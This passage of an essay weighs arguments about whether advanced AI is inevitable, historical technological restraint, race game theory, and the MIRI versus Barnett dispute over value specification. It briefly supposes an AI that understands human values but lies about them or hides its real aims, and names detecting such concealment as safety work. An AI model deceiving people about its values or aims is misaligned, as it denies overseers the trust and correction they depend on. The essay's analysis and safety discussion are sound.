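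Drago also argues that people who really thought their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This is less convincing, because the founders of Mechanize say they want to hasten full automation, and an outcome can be certain while its date is open. But if effort can bring the date forward, it can presumably also push it back, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. Many proposals for slowing AI aim only to delay it, so Barnett and colleagues could be right about where technology is going and still give no reason to reject these proposals. Their essay also ends with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

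Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores a possible change in how well humanity coordinates. A civilization that acted more deliberately could choose among technologies. That seems right as an objection to complete determinism, but a government can't use it to predict whether coordination will improve in the next few years.

### Technologies that people held back

Restraint is more common than determinists suggest. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

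Grace also gives an example of a technology that was delayed even though nobody was trying to slow it down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. So even a very large incentive can take a decade to have any effect.

In a thread, Thierry (2026), who studies the climate movement, gives two cases that sound closer to AI. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and thirty years later there is still no credible report of a cloned person. In the 1990s China was marketing a laser weapon designed to blind soldiers, but in 1995 it and the other major powers agreed to ban such weapons.

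Both cases differ from AI. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, and many people find the idea repugnant. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept many other ways to disable an enemy and could still use lasers to measure distance. Companies already earn a lot of money from AI, and developers use much the same chips and methods for harmless products as for dangerous ones. Banning AI would therefore mean giving up far more, and cheaters would benefit sooner.

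AI is easier to control than cloning in one respect. Thierry points out that frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make, and that the United States already restricts who can buy them. A cloning laboratory would also be much easier to hide than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. This advantage will shrink if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

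Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology that nobody could prevent, while Thierry cites them as a success for restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Both descriptions are accurate. The failure to prevent nuclear weapons matters most if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe with AI, but their limited spread is more encouraging if the danger grows with the number of developers.

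All of these lists are selective. People who defend restraint choose technologies that societies stopped, and determinists choose ones that spread anyway. Historians also find it easier to study a machine that exists than one that somebody quietly decided not to build, so histories of technology probably make restraint look rarer than it was.

### When does a rival's choice force yours?

Grace also questions whether AI is a race. In a simple arms race between two countries, weapons cost one unit, and a country that arms alone takes all ten units its rival owns. Each country does better by arming, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that building AI destroys everything both countries have. The table shows the average result for one country.

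| | The other country builds | The other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the other country does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start. With the same costs and prizes, building is better whatever the other country does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and holding back is better if it is above 90 percent. So whether "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to build depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is, which the history of past inventions can't show.

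Grace says the numbers are made up, and researchers typically estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, which would favour building in this game. But she has another model in which safety work also helps a rival. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. The other side's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than raising its own chance of winning.

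In a 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained when competition takes such choices away. He said that a new technology opens a door and competition "forces us through". Historians who study a single invention see people arguing, choosing and making mistakes, while those who compare whole societies over centuries see regular trends. Dafoe thinks both are right about what they study, and that military and economic competition connects the two.

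His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, Japan lost much of the technology and went without it for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

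According to this account, competition determines the outcome when a technology gives a real advantage, at least one group uses it, and that group can reach the others. Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island and stronger countries left it alone. Leading AI developers have no such protection, because they compete for the same customers and their governments watch each other closely. A country that gave up advanced AI alone would probably face the same problem as Japan, and much sooner. But if all the leading developers held back together, competition couldn't force any of them to proceed. Holding back together would be difficult but not obviously impossible if there were few enough developers.

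Dafoe works for one of these developers, which stands to benefit if people believe that competition leaves it little choice. But he worked on determinism in his doctoral thesis in the early 2010s, long before he joined the company.

### Does foreseeing scaling make someone right about safety?

A person who expected larger models to keep improving knew something valuable, but judging whether advanced AI will be safe also requires knowing what a very capable system will try to do, whether its developers could correct it, and how companies and governments will behave under pressure. A researcher can test a scaling forecast within months by training a bigger model and measuring its error. People have much less experience to learn from when they judge safety, and the most important mistakes may become visible only when it is too late to fix them.

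As a rough comparison, OpenAI's founders were largely right by 2017 about how much compute they would need, but they had badly misjudged how their own organization would develop. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, should govern the new laboratory. Its researchers could become rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The five-person board never formed, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-seeking arm that gave its staff a stake in the company's success.

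Some forecasts about safety policy are hard to score even when they come true. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI did become less open, but nobody has shown whether this made AI safer.

There is still a reasonable case for giving some extra trust to people who expected powerful AI early. They had more years to think about its risks, and some of them did useful work. Dafoe notes that people motivated by AGI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Foresight about capabilities also helps directly with some safety questions, such as whether next year's models will be able to help someone build a weapon.

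A good record on scaling should earn someone less extra trust on questions about what an AI will want or how to govern it. Amodei and Kokotajlo both took the growth of language models seriously early on. Amodei now runs a company that builds some of the most capable models, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Someone who trusts everyone with a good record on scaling will get conflicting advice and will still have to examine their arguments about safety.

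### Did either theory of AI progress predict GPT-3?

Safety theorists also claim successful predictions for their own views. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, held a written debate about how AI would develop with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress that could be forecast by extending trends. Yudkowsky thought measurable trends were little help in predicting the changes that mattered most, and he expected AI to improve itself very suddenly at some point.

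Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-3 should have surprised gradualists. In a related discussion, someone who shared Christiano's view replied that GPT-3's score on a standard test of predicting text was roughly on trend. Gwern asked whether anyone in 2018 had said which abilities would appear at which model size, and the answer was no. But nobody could name a gradualist who had called GPT-3's abilities impossible or very unlikely. The gradualists had forecast GPT-3's score well, but neither side had forecast its abilities, so GPT-3 is weak evidence for choosing between them.

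Christiano tried to arrange a better test by offering his own forecasts for one or ten specific abilities if Yudkowsky would name them. He wanted an outcome that would show at least one of them that he was wrong. Yudkowsky guessed that a network of GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if researchers found the right way to train it. He wouldn't say when, because he thought such timing was extremely hard to predict. Christiano answered that good translation from a model that size wouldn't surprise him.

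An event that both theories expect can't favour either of them. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky expected progress to look more or less gradual until shortly before the sudden jump, so years of gradual progress would fit both his view and Christiano's. Such progress therefore can't refute Yudkowsky's view or give it much support.

A commenter used Go to illustrate a useful forecast. Programs and human players are rated on the same scale, so a forecaster can project when the programs' rising ratings will reach the level of human professionals. That gives a date for the first wins, even though the number of wins then jumps from almost none to many. For language models, nobody had worked out the equivalent threshold, which is how low the error had to be before a model could do arithmetic or earn money.

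### Understanding values and caring about them

Another dispute concerns whether language models have refuted earlier warnings. Yudkowsky once illustrated the difficulty of instructing a powerful AI with a story about a genie. Someone asks the genie to get their mother away from a burning building, and it throws her out of the building because the wish didn't say she should be safe. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. Mickey wants the broom to fill a cauldron, but it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of what could go wrong.

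GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly and, unlike the genie or the broom, generally does what people mean. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, says they had presented two hard problems. The first was to obtain a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. The second was to make an AI care about what that function recommends. Because of how GPT-4 behaves, Barnett thinks the first problem is turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

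MIRI's defenders reply that its warnings were mainly about a system's goals, and that they always expected advanced AI to understand people. Dated records support this. MIRI's technical agenda, in print by 2017, warned that it is "not sufficient" to build a system smart enough to work out the intended goals. It compared such a system to people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable and still use contraception. But the agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out human intentions in a form a machine could use, and proposed that machines learn them instead.

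Barnett argues that users can get a model's moral judgments by asking. An AI that understood people's values but lied about them, or stayed silent, would be much less useful for this purpose. He accepts that MIRI never claimed an advanced AI would fail to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. Soares answers that he was worried about finding goals that would still be good if something far more powerful than a person pursued them to the limit. He says the hard part was never everyday sense, such as knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

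Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "human values". Barnett means the judgments ordinary people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers often mean what people would conclude with much more knowledge and reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence about ordinary judgments but poor evidence about the ideal ones. Barnett replies that the genie in the story needed only ordinary judgment, since anyone knows not to throw someone's mother out of a building.

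Both sides could be right. Suppose someone thought people had a 50 percent chance of specifying good goals in time and a 20 percent chance of making an AI care about them. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 10 percent. If language models solve the specification problem completely, the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, but this person would still expect failure.

MIRI's researchers were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. GPT-4's skill with language makes this look mistaken, though the remark was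 partly a joke and "modestly" is imprecise. That skill also doesn't show what goals a more powerful AI would have.

Quotations can't settle the rest of the dispute, because the old claims rarely included a date, a type of system or a result that would prove them wrong. "Specifying human values is hard" could mean that the task takes a century or just more than a day. A more useful claim from 2010 would have been that, by 2025, no program would agree with most people on 90 percent of everyday moral questions unless its designers had programmed in the answers. Without such a standard, each side can choose the meaning that fits what happened, and may sincerely remember having meant it. Barnett offered to work out a precise bet with anyone who doubted that AI would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do. He also wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than whether it made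 mistakes ten years earlier.

### Preparing for AI that might not come

People who reject inevitability can also wrongly conclude that there is no need to prepare. Even someone who gives an international ban on dangerous AI a 70 percent chance of success should want a plan in case it fails. Japan's long restraint left it with little time to prepare once Perry arrived. A ban needs preparation too, because governments can't enforce a limit on training runs until someone develops a way to detect those runs.

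Dafoe uses the seatbelt as an example of good preparation. He says people could have invented it before the car and had it ready when cars became common, instead of waiting decades. He admits that such planning is hard, because it requires knowing what technology is coming and what it will do. It can also be unnecessary. If safety researchers hadn't developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies might have done so about two years later, because customers want assistants that follow instructions.

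The inevitability argument applies to some safety work as well as to AI itself. Dafoe recommends concentrating on protections that the market won't provide in time. One example is detecting whether a system is hiding its real aims, since today's products may give companies little reason to solve that problem before more capable systems make it urgent.
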